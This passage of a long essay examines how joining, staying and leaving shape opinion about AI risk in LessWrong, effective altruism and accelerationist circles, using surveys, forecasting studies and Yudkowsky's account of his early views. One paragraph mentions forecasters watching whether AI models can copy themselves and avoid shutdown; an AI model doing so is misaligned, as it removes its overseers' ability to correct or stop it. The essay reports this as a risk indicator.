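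Another group joined the safety side after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 it gained the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. Justen says that as the coalition grew, it took up job losses, child safety and the power of AI companies alongside extinction. An average across this camp in 2023 would have included thousands of people who would not have been counted in 2013, including some with no opinion about extinction.

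The best record of who joined Yudkowsky's side comes from LessWrong, a forum that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he wrote for in the 2000s. Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009. They call the survey a census, although answering is voluntary. The 2011 figures come from *2011 Survey Results*, and later censuses asked most of the same questions.

| Census respondents | 2011 | 2012 | 2023 |
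|---|---|---|---|
| There since *Overcoming Bias* | 27.7% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 18.0% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Came through Scott Alexander's blogs | – | – | 16.3% |
| Came through a friend | 11.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Worked in or studied AI | 3.9% | 3.3% | 15.6% |
| Average age | 27.2 | 27.8 | 30.5 |

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic, was the largest single source of readers in 2023. The organiser of that year's census suspected that this was left over from the years when Yudkowsky was still writing it, and so looked only at people who had found the community within the previous five years. The story still came first, at 21.5%, followed by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Slate Star Codex* and its successor, *Astral Codex Ten*, at 18.5%.

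These routes matter because they introduced newcomers to different attitudes. People who joined the Extropians in 1996 found a group that advertised its optimism, while readers who finished the Harry Potter story and looked up its author found a man who had been worrying about AI for about a decade. The story also expresses transhumanist hopes, since its hero wants to abolish death, so its readers met hope and worry together, from the same writer. Anyone put off by either could go elsewhere. The census organiser thought the story had reached "a genuinely different audience" from the one that reads blog posts on an economics professor's website.

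A change in who joins a group can look like an effect of belonging to it. In 2011, a commenter on the census results found that people with stronger ties to LessWrong were more libertarian. The difference depended almost entirely on how long ago people had joined, and it disappeared when the commenter measured involvement by how much they had read and how highly other users rated their posts. The commenter guessed that *Overcoming Bias* had been a fairly libertarian blog, so the earliest readers arrived with those views, while later recruits, more of whom came from outside America, did not.

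The same commenter found that more involved members also gave higher chances of a global catastrophe, and this link did not depend on how long ago people had joined. This could be because the reading persuades people, because worried people read more, or because calm people lose interest before they have read much.

The share of respondents who work in or study AI (the second-to-last row of the table) rose about fourfold between 2011 and 2023. This raises a similar puzzle, because the percentages would be the same whether LessWrong readers went into AI, perhaps because the site convinced them that it was important, or people already in AI started to read LessWrong. In the identity, the first explanation counts as change within people who stayed, and the second as an effect of those who joined.

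### Turnover and age

Turnover on LessWrong was high early on. Of the 2012 census respondents who said whether they had taken the 2011 census, more than half had not. The organiser estimated that, of about 1,200 respondents, 500 had taken the earlier census, 400 had been around at the time but hadn't taken it, and 300, a quarter of the total, had arrived within the past year.

The site's regular writers were a more stable group than its readers. About three-quarters of the people who had written for the main section had taken the previous census, compared with about a quarter of those who only read. The average opinion in a community like this can depend heavily on who is passing through, even if it has a settled core of well-known writers.

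The 2023 figures fit this pattern. If newcomers had made up a quarter of respondents every year, and everyone else had been equally likely to drop out, only about 6% of the 2023 respondents would have found the community more than ten years earlier. The actual share was 18% (92 of 525). Either recruitment had slowed or veterans were less likely to drop out than others, and probably both. Even so, 55% of respondents had found the community within the previous five years, so most of them could not have taken part in the 2016 census.

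Age lets us put numbers into the identity, because everyone who stays gets older at the same rate. Between the 2012 and 2023 censuses, the average age rose by 2.7 years, from 27.8 to 30.5. Anyone who took both aged 11 years, so leaving and joining must have lowered the average by 11 − 2.7 = 8.3 years. Even when many people leave and join, the average can barely change. In *2011 Survey Results*, the average respondent was only about a week older than in spring 2009, although everyone who had been there in 2009 was more than two years older.

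Nobody knows the figure for opinions that corresponds to those 11 years. If LessWrong's average risk estimate rises by ten points, the people who stayed may have raised their estimates by ten points, raised them by 30, or lowered them.

The organiser of the 2023 LessWrong census saw no trend in average age between 2011 and 2016, but respondents were clearly older by 2022. People in their twenties made up about 60% of respondents in 2011 and 43% in 2023. *2022 Survey Results* compares LessWrong with Britney Spears fans and churches, whose average age also tends to rise, and suggests that LessWrong is "probably a community people find and age out of". There were only small or partial censuses between 2016 and 2022, so nobody can say when the change happened. The organiser was also wary of comparing ages across years, partly because the age distribution looked rather different in 2022 and 2023.

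Age could affect what members want even if it doesn't affect what they expect. In the calculations about delay, a person in their twenties would live long enough to wait decades for a cure for ageing, while a person of 70 would not. LessWrong kept attracting people in their twenties, while the Extropians who stayed Extropians grew old. If LessWrong's members are more patient than the Extropians, their younger age could be the reason.

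The 2023 organiser also tried to find out whether the same people were still there, growing older, or whether different people were replacing them, by looking for bumps in the age data. The 2011 census had unusually many people aged 21 and 23, and the 2012 census had unusually many aged 22 and 24, as one would expect if the same people had come back. But the organiser could not follow those bumps into later censuses by eye, and hours of trying to do it mathematically produced no result.

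A second attempt used how many years people said they had been in the community. The 2012 census had a spike at five years, which should have appeared at 15 years in 2022, but the 2022 spike was at 16. That spike moved forward by one year in 2023, as expected. The organiser wondered whether somebody had miscounted by a year or whether the 2012 and 2022 spikes were unrelated.

Success would have shown only that a group of people of a certain age was still around. To learn whether those people had become more or less worried, someone would have to compare each person's answers across censuses.

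The boundary one draws around the community also matters. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses from readers of Alexander's current blog, more than ten times as many as the LessWrong census received in 2023. Many people read both the blog and LessWrong, but counting all of Alexander's readers as members still adds thousands of people to the community and may change its average opinion, even if nobody has joined or left.

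### How joining can set hope against fear

Selection can do more than move an average. It can create a link between two traits that have nothing to do with each other.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 10% are hopeful about AI and 10% are fearful of it. The two traits are independent, so 10% of the hopeful people are fearful, and so are 10% of the rest:

- 10 people are both hopeful and fearful.
- 90 are hopeful only.
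- 90 are fearful only.
- 810 are neither.

Now suppose that everyone who is hopeful, fearful or both joins a community that discusses AI, and nobody else does. The community has 190 members. Of its 100 hopeful members, 10 are fearful, which is still 10%. The other 90 members are not hopeful, so 100% of them must be fearful.

Hope, then, has not changed anyone's fear, though it appears to reduce fear strongly inside the community. The correlation between the two is zero in the whole population but −0.9 among members, close to the minimum of −1. It is negative among members only because the community excludes the 810 people who feel neither.

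Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes (hope and fear) collide in one effect (joining). Looking only at people who joined distorts the relation between the causes. This is a confound for the complacency hypothesis, since a survey of the 190 members would find just what the hypothesis predicts.

Real circles differ from this toy case, partly because some people who are neither hopeful nor fearful also join. Many LessWrong readers came for the Harry Potter story or for advice on thinking clearly, and in 2023 some respondents asked for a button that would hide every post about AI. If a fifth of the 810 indifferent people in the toy case also joined, the share of fearful people among members who are not hopeful would fall from 100% to 36%. This would make the false opposition much weaker but would not remove it.

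How hope and fear combine also matters. In the toy case, being fearful doesn't make a hopeful person more likely to join, because one reason is enough. Suppose instead that an indifferent person has a 1% chance of joining, and that hope and fear each multiply that chance by ten, so that a person with both is certain to join. The community would then have, on average, about eight indifferent members, nine who are only hopeful, nine who are only fearful, and ten who are both. About 53% of its hopeful members would be fearful, and so would about 53% of the rest, so there would be no false opposition between hope and fear.

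In that version, more than half of the hopeful members are fearful, compared with 10% of hopeful people in general. Selection alone could have produced this difference, so the members who both long for superintelligence and dread it don't establish the contrary reading of the split, that hope doesn't dull anyone's sense of danger. Someone who met only the members might still draw that conclusion.

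LessWrong may be closer to this second version. Yudkowsky wrote about the promise and danger of superintelligence together, so a reader who cared about both had two reasons to stay. In 2012, the census organiser found that belief in drastic life extension and belief in catastrophic risk clustered together, along with other ideas from science fiction. In the first toy case, the two beliefs would have been less likely to occur together. This is weak evidence, because thinking that people will live to 1,000 is different from hoping to, and the question about catastrophes also covered pandemics and nuclear war.

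The public argument between accelerationists and risk advocates looks more like the first version. People rarely become well known for having no strong feelings about AI, so the indifferent 810 are almost entirely absent. If Verdon is right that Twitter's algorithm favoured the two extremes, the algorithm also hid people with mixed feelings, such as Wood. Someone who learned about the subject from Twitter in 2023 would have seen hopeful people on one side and fearful people on the other, and the split would have looked much the same even if hope had no effect on fear.

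## Who leaves, and why those who stay agree

People who leave these circles often do so because an argument failed to convince them. Those who stay then agree with one another more than the original members did. This agreement can feel to them like the result of careful study, whether or not they are right.

### Arguments in rounds

*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, quotes a blog post in which the economist Philip Trammell described how this happens. Someone comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, and listens to a first round of arguments for it. How convincing each person finds an argument is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero across people. Those who find the first round too weak leave, while those who think the claim deserves more of their time stay and raise their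 remaining objections, which its supporters answer with a second round.

Suppose 1,000 people start, and each has a 70% chance of accepting whatever they hear in any round.

| Round | Hear the argument | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

About 240 people hear the fifth argument and 168 of them accept it. A believer can then truthfully say that 70% of the people who studied the subject most agree. But if all 1,000 had heard all five arguments, only 168, or 17%, would have accepted every one.

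The 832 people who left also look unimpressive to those who stayed. They disagree about what is wrong with the claim, since 300 of them object to the first argument, 210 to the second, and so on. Whichever argument a sceptic rejects, 70% of the people who heard it accepted it. Trammell calls the believers' position "extremely secure-feeling", and they would feel just as secure if the claim were false.

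Truth can still make a difference if true claims tend to have better arguments. Suppose each argument for a false claim persuades 60% of its hearers instead of 70%. Then 130 people reach the fifth round and 78 of them accept the last argument. Agreement in that round is 60% instead of 70%, which an outsider would hardly notice. But the number who accept all five arguments has fallen by more than half, from 168 to 78. Most of the evidence about whether the claim is true is therefore in how many people left, which those who remain can't see.

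The same applies to accelerationists. A newcomer to their circles might hear that AI will end scarcity, that people will die if it is delayed, that regulation will put the technology in a few hands, that competing AIs will keep one another in check, and that the stories of doom are fiction. Those who accept all five claims will find that most others who followed the arguments this far agree with them. So each camp can honestly report that informed people share its view, though the two views contradict each other. This can happen even if nobody in either camp is hopeful or frightened.

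Hope could still affect who stays. Suppose half of the 1,000 are hopeful people who accept each accelerationist argument 90% of the time, while the other half accept each one 50% of the time. Then 359 people remain to hear the fifth argument. Of those 359, 91% are hopeful and 87% accept the argument. If hope made the arguments seem stronger to the hopeful people than they were, this would be a form of the complacency hypothesis. But the numbers would be the same if the first half were people who distrust regulators, so we can't tell from a circle full of calm and hopeful people which trait led them to accept the arguments.

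A bad opening argument can protect later ones from criticism. In an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces, a writer called 1a3orn compares this to email fraud, where an implausible story screens out people who would waste the fraudster's time by catching on later. Suppose 1,000 people hear five arguments in turn, each of which persuades 70% of those still listening. About 532 people accept the first argument but reject a later one. If the first argument persuades only 20%, that number falls to 152, so the claim has fewer believers but also far fewer informed critics. An abrasive leader has the same effect, because people who might have refuted him stop reading. 1a3orn adds that nobody has to intend any of this, since belief systems built this way tend to survive.

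### Whether the critics' answers count

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, replied to Noosphere89 that he had once hesitated to accept the case for AI risk for a similar reason. The arguments were complicated, and he could imagine clever people convincing him even if the arguments were wrong. He changed his mind over four years, partly because he read the critics, who often didn't seem to have understood the main points. If able people try to refute a claim and do it badly, that is some evidence for the claim.

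Bad answers from critics are weaker evidence than they look, though, because Trammell's model predicts them in any case. Someone who left after the first round may have spent an evening on the subject and never heard the reply to their objection. They have no reason to spend years improving that objection, while some supporters work on their side of the argument full time. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence but thought the selection was strong enough to limit what anyone could learn from it. Arnold has since read critics who address most of the real points. They haven't persuaded him that the risk is small, though he thinks some of their arguments might change what people should do about it. His reaction to these critics is better evidence because they had not left early.

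Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky's, thinks people make too much of selection, since every widespread claim faces some. People presumably say twelve-syllable sentences a little less often than eleven-syllable ones, but they can still judge whether a twelve-syllable sentence is true. When both sides of a question have had advocates for decades, he argues, selection usually means that a reader has to spend a few more minutes looking for the best arguments.

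Bensinger is right that selection is no reason to stop judging the arguments themselves. Trammell's model is mainly a warning to people who judge by how many others agree. But Bensinger's remedy works only if somebody has already written down the best counterarguments. If the people who could have written them left early, no search will find them. Evidence about what happens when sceptics stay would help.

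### Sceptics who stayed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a test in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work by 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

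The two sides barely converged. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the new attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood each other.

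This counts against the idea that anyone who studies the case for AI risk for long enough will accept it. The sceptics put in two full working weeks, and their estimates moved by two hundredths of a percentage point. The result counts equally against the idea that worried people have never met a good sceptic.

Some of the disagreement was about the kind of reasoning that Trammell's model describes. The sceptics tended to doubt that long theoretical arguments are much use in forecasting, while the worried participants were more willing to rely on them. In ordinary life, people who doubt such arguments would probably leave a group built on them after a round or two, while people who rely on them would stay.

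Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included disasters short of extinction, such as a collapse in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

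The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best indicators they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. For both groups, another highly informative sign was whether their own peers had changed their minds. Relying on peers is reasonable if they are a fair sample of informed people, but Trammell's model gives a reason to think they often are not.

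The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than ordinary newcomers. With 11 people on each side, one or two can shift a median. The forecasts all date from the spring of 2023, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

### People who had not come to listen

Most people never volunteer to hear about AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which Katja Grace and Nathan Young tried the arguments on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. They recruited participants through an online service and, as far as Grace could remember, selected them only for living in America. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

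In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. On average, estimates rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which predicted only that AI would contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although only two others raised estimates less. In the first poll, where Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged.

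Some of this movement is noise. People who answered with a slider moved more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it used 5% as an example of an expert estimate, which was lower than many participants' earlier answers.

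AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and reading a paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for a conversation. Still, a single argument had very little effect on people who had not chosen the subject, and the order of the results depended heavily on whether the argument came with a counterargument. If most people would react this way, those who go on to a second round are already unusual.

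People who choose to attend a talk react differently. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers before and after.

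Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be matched, the median beforehand was already in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the part about companies, gave a median of 5%. After the event, the audience's median was in the 60–80% range.

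The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 a lower one. The median appears to jump by 20 points because people were choosing between seven broad ranges, so only a few had to change their answers to move it across a boundary.

Newcomers moved most:

- Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs.
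- Of the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, 39% went up and 10% went down.
- Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% went up and 3% went down.
- Of the 10 who called themselves experts, nobody went up and two went down.

Familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk. If study alone produced agreement, those who knew the arguments best should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The test is imperfect, because newcomers who choose to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die are probably more worried than most newcomers.

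Of the 129 people who answered the study's first survey, 40 have no matching answer to the second. If 24 of those 40 had become less worried and the other 16 had not changed, decreases in worry would have outnumbered increases. Kestin and Soares were also the moderator and the speaker, and they acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more concern after the talk, even in an anonymous poll. The event shows that an hour with a risk advocate can raise concern in an interested audience, at least for the evening, but not how a random audience would respond.

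### When the moderates go

Trammell's sceptics leave one by one, as each meets an argument they can't accept, but a shock can make many people leave at once. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, considered why cults sometimes become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given away their property because flying saucers are coming can't bear to think they were wrong, so each believes more strongly.

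Yudkowsky suggested that a group can become more fervent even if none of its members do. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of the rest. Similarly, the first members to leave after a failed prophecy are probably the most doubtful, so the average conviction of those who remain rises. The remaining members then argue without the people who used to restrain them.

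One departure can lead to another. For example, nine people might put the risk from AI at 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%, averaging 50%. After a quarrel, anyone at least 20 points below the average feels out of place and leaves. The three lowest go, and the average rises to 65%. The person at 40%, who used to be close to the middle, is now 25 points below the average and leaves too. That raises the average to 70%, which pushes out the person at 50%. The four who remain average 75%, though none of them has changed their mind. If those furthest above the average leave instead, the same process makes a group of accelerationists calmer.

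*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* includes a case from a transhumanist mailing list, though the quarrel was about politics. A few members who favoured social democratic transhumanism insulted the libertarians so fiercely that most of them left and most of the others stopped posting. The list then moved well to the left. Yudkowsky gives no figures, and he was a participant, but the case shows that people in these circles sometimes leave over opinions. He advised tolerating dissenters longer than seems justified, because once they leave, somebody else becomes the oddest person in the group.

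He may not have been the first to think of it. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a later LessWrong post, credits the political scientist Russell Hardin with the same idea.

A group can also become more extreme without anyone leaving. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) discusses group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further after talking to one another. In the three-part sum for a group's average, group polarisation counts as change in the people who stay, and evaporative cooling counts as the effect of people leaving.

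### The cult that may not have hardened

Yudkowsky's example of a member walking out comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers first. According to the book, the group had done little to attract converts before the aliens failed to arrive. Afterwards, Martin announced that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and her followers began eagerly spreading the word.

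In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that nearly all of this is wrong. The group had been seeking converts for months through magazines, press releases and talks with local teenagers. It soon broke up after the flood didn't come. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

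The researchers had also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged this belief. On the night itself, he criticised Martin's first attempt to explain the aliens' absence and walked out. He then returned and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about God's mercy only after that. In his notes, Riecken wrote that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

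Kelly's account only partly undermines Yudkowsky's idea. Kelly confirms that doubters left first. One new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back, and several others left before the final deadline. But he disputes that a more fervent core remained. If he is right, there was no hardening of belief for either dissonance or departures to explain.

Later studies that Kelly cites also don't support the theory. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost conviction and enthusiasm as well as members. If only the doubters had left, the group's average conviction should have risen. Failed predictions also weakened recruitment by the Jehovah's Witnesses, another of Yudkowsky's examples. This is less of a problem for him, because a smaller and more fervent group might still recruit fewer people.

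Kelly adds that scholars overestimate how often cults survive a failed prophecy because surviving cults are easier to find. This is Trammell's point about people, applied to groups. Anyone who looks only at the movements still arguing about AI will miss those whose members lost interest and left.

Kelly's paper has not ended the dispute. In a news report on the paper, *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's reporter notes that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older account (quoted in the blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, 2025). One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected Kelly of overselling the discrepancy, but had read neither the book nor the archives.

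Kelly's own evidence gives a better reason for caution. Martin and her two closest followers went on believing in messages from aliens, but Kelly doesn't count this as persistence because they had dropped the original prophecy. One of the two, Charles Laughead, later suggested that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it could also be the kind of face-saving reinterpretation that Festinger had in mind. The evidence that the group collapsed is strong, but it is less certain that its leaders admitted to themselves that they had been wrong.

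### Leaving effective altruism

Effective altruists, who include many AI risk advocates, have kept better records of who joins and leaves their movement than any transhumanist group has. In *EA Survey 2024*, Pedersen and Moss report about 1,850 responses about which causes to prioritize. More engaged respondents gave AI risk a higher priority. When asked how the movement should divide its resources, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, meaning those that concern the far future or global catastrophes, while less engaged respondents gave them 29.7%. For helping people in the near term, the shares were 29.6% and 45.8%. Engagement predicted these choices better than age, sex, being a student or the year someone joined.

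An earlier report in the series, *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, shows a similar gap, though in priorities rather than risk estimates. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave top priority only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a near-term one. The less engaged were more evenly divided, at 26% and 31%.

Trammell's model would produce this pattern if people unconvinced by the longtermist arguments drifted to the edge of the movement. The pattern would also appear if involvement persuaded people or if worried people got more involved, and either could also explain the views of LessWrong's more involved members.

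Some people seem to have drifted away unhappy. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the surveys, questioned members again around the end of 2023, a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 soon after the collapse to 6.77, and 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year. The complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk, but also poor leadership and a lack of diversity, so the 39% can't all be attributed to AI.

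Estimates of how many people leave altogether vary widely. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, counted people as dropouts if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working in careers it considers high-impact. His five-year estimates, as reported in *Retention in EA*, were 10% for people who were highly engaged, enthusiastic and had friends in the movement, 20% for its 2,000 most engaged members, and 30% for engaged people without those social ties. The same page gives figures of 14–26% for vegetarians and 54% for keen members of a Southern Baptist youth ministry.

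Peter Wildeford estimated a higher dropout rate among less committed people, about 40% after four or five years, by comparing the years in which survey respondents said they had joined. Only 27% of respondents could be matched by email address from one survey to another, but that figure misses people who changed their addresses.

Estimates of how many people leave depend on what counts as leaving. In 2014, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, found that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% stopped answering messages (Wildeford, *EA Survey 2018*). At those rates, it would lose 8% of its members over five years if the silent ones are still giving, and 28% if they are not.

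Even the higher rates would change the movement's opinions only slowly. Suppose 500 members put AI first and 500 put global poverty first, and that Todd's lowest rate applies to the first group and his highest to the second. After five years, 450 of the first group and 350 of the second would remain. The share who put AI first would have risen from 50% to 56% without anyone changing their mind. This example favours a large effect, because Todd's rates are for different levels of engagement, not different opinions about AI. Departures on this scale could explain some of AI's rise in the surveys since 2015, but probably not most of it.

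Many members did change their minds. Rethink Priorities found in the 2019 survey that 42% of respondents had switched causes since joining, and that 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. That is about 23% of all respondents, though some others will have moved the opposite way. But only people still in the movement answered, so someone who had switched from AI to malaria, found fewer people to talk to and left would not appear in the figures.

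## Stories people tell about changing their minds

Several people in the quarrel over AI have changed sides and later explained why in public. These conversion narratives look like better evidence about motive than any membership figures, which can't show whether hope made someone careless. A convert may say that it did, and Yudkowsky has said something close to that. He had also been writing in public for years before he changed his mind, so other people can compare his story with what he wrote at the time.

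### What Yudkowsky says moved him

In September 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his younger self, whom he calls "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001", depending on the year. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he describes reading a book at age nine in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered people who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky came away thinking that scientists and engineers were the good guys and that the bad guys were the sort of people who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines. He says he read such books through a lens of hope. He distrusted anyone who pointed out that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they wanted either applause or regulation.

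Yudkowsky's optimism first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule. Other enthusiasts said that people could easily defend themselves against nanotech weapons. He replied that a wall of diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb, and by the end of the argument he had noticed that humanity might die out. He recalls thinking that he must have been "too emotionally attached to the benefits" and must have flinched away from the thought of extinction.

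His confession supports the complacency hypothesis less than it first appears to. He had already been planning to rush AI. The danger he had missed was nanotechnology, and noticing it made him want AI even sooner, so that AI would arrive first.

He came to fear AI for a different reason. In 1997, he assumed that any superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) sets out the argument he used to defend this. If life has no meaning, nothing anyone does is better or worse than anything else, so that case can be ignored. If life has a meaning, it is probably too hard for humans to find, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. Either way, nobody has a good reason not to build one. He later thought his mistake was to assume that a logic that could compel any possible mind to act would be the same thing that people mean by "right".

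Yudkowsky began to doubt this in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he says he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute, would presumably be one of them. The gap in the theory seemed minor, but Yudkowsky was a perfectionist and wanted to close it. To do that, he had to try for the first time to work out how to put a morality into a machine.

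According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), the decisive moment came while Yudkowsky was writing a science-fiction story he never finished. Its plot turned on a device that forced certain outcomes without thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process could steer the future anywhere, depending on the goal someone had given it. He then saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into tools nobody would use.

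Yudkowsky gives more than one answer about the part hope played in his mistake, so people on both sides of the argument about hope can quote him accurately. In *Raised in Technophilia* (17 September), hope shaped how he saw everything. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (19 September), he wrote that his "ultimate flaw" was not technophilia, and that he would have been fine if he had attacked his own position as hard as he attacked other people's. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he mostly blames two other things: an AI researcher who says "I'm not ready to write code" loses status, and, like a teenager who won't wear a seat belt, he had never felt that failure could really happen to him. He adds that he might also have flinched from slowing progress towards the Singularity.

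Taken at face value, the account supports a narrower claim than the complacency hypothesis. Yudkowsky says that he overlooked the risk, managing "to never see it in the first place", and that he saw it once the topic came up. He doesn't say that he considered it and put it too low. Hope would then have affected which questions he asked, but not necessarily his answers. This makes it harder to test the hypothesis by asking people for their risk estimates, because asking brings the topic up.

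### The account against the dated texts

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. He also refused to reread his old writings because he found it too painful. The posts are therefore recollections he hadn't checked against those writings, though much of the old material survives.

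Some of it supports him. On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay called *Staring Into The Singularity* to the Extropian mailing list. The announcement already gives the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as getting to the Singularity as fast as possible, so the declaration that Justen reproduces from around 1998 was about two years old by then. It doesn't mention nanotechnology or a race. By September 1998, he was telling the list that the choice was between a Singularity and death in a nuclear or nanotech war. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, aims to finish the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to beat "other, more destructive technologies".

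A short announcement can leave things out, but in 2008 he described the plan as coming first and the reason about nanotechnology as coming later. When a plan survives a change in the reasons for it, something else probably motivated it, which in this case could have been hope or ambition.

The archive also supports Yudkowsky's claim that he meant to build the AI. In August 1999, someone on the list explained that times might become too interesting for "monkeys" to survive. Yudkowsky (1999) replied that with a worldwide computer network, some open-source AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology lab, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". By 2001, he was taking the danger more seriously. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asks whether a machine mind would be safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile. This fits his account that he accepted safety was a problem well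 before he gave up his plan.

One text fits Yudkowsky's later account of his younger self much less well. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes a young man who acknowledged risks on paper but to whom disaster was never real. Yet on 7 September 1998, he posted *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* to the list. He wrote that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the entire human race. His dedication to the Singularity, he said, was "fairly unaffected" by whether such probabilities were 0% or 90%.

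This doesn't quite contradict him. He also wrote in 1998 that he could weigh the arguments "calmly and without worry", which is how someone might write about a disaster that wasn't real to him. And *My Naturalistic Awakening* says only that he had never admitted that his design would *definitely* and *pointlessly* kill everyone. In 1998, he thought that it might kill everyone and that this could serve some purpose.

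In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky accepted the risk, much as accelerationists do when they welcome machine successors. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". We would expect someone made complacent by hope to underestimate the danger instead. When another member objected that they couldn't rely on surviving, Yudkowsky replied the next day that they could not assume a 90% chance, but could behave as if they had one. He now describes the views he held then as a mistake in reasoning about morality. An outsider could just as well say that his values changed. If so, part of the field's most famous conversion has little to do with underestimating the danger.

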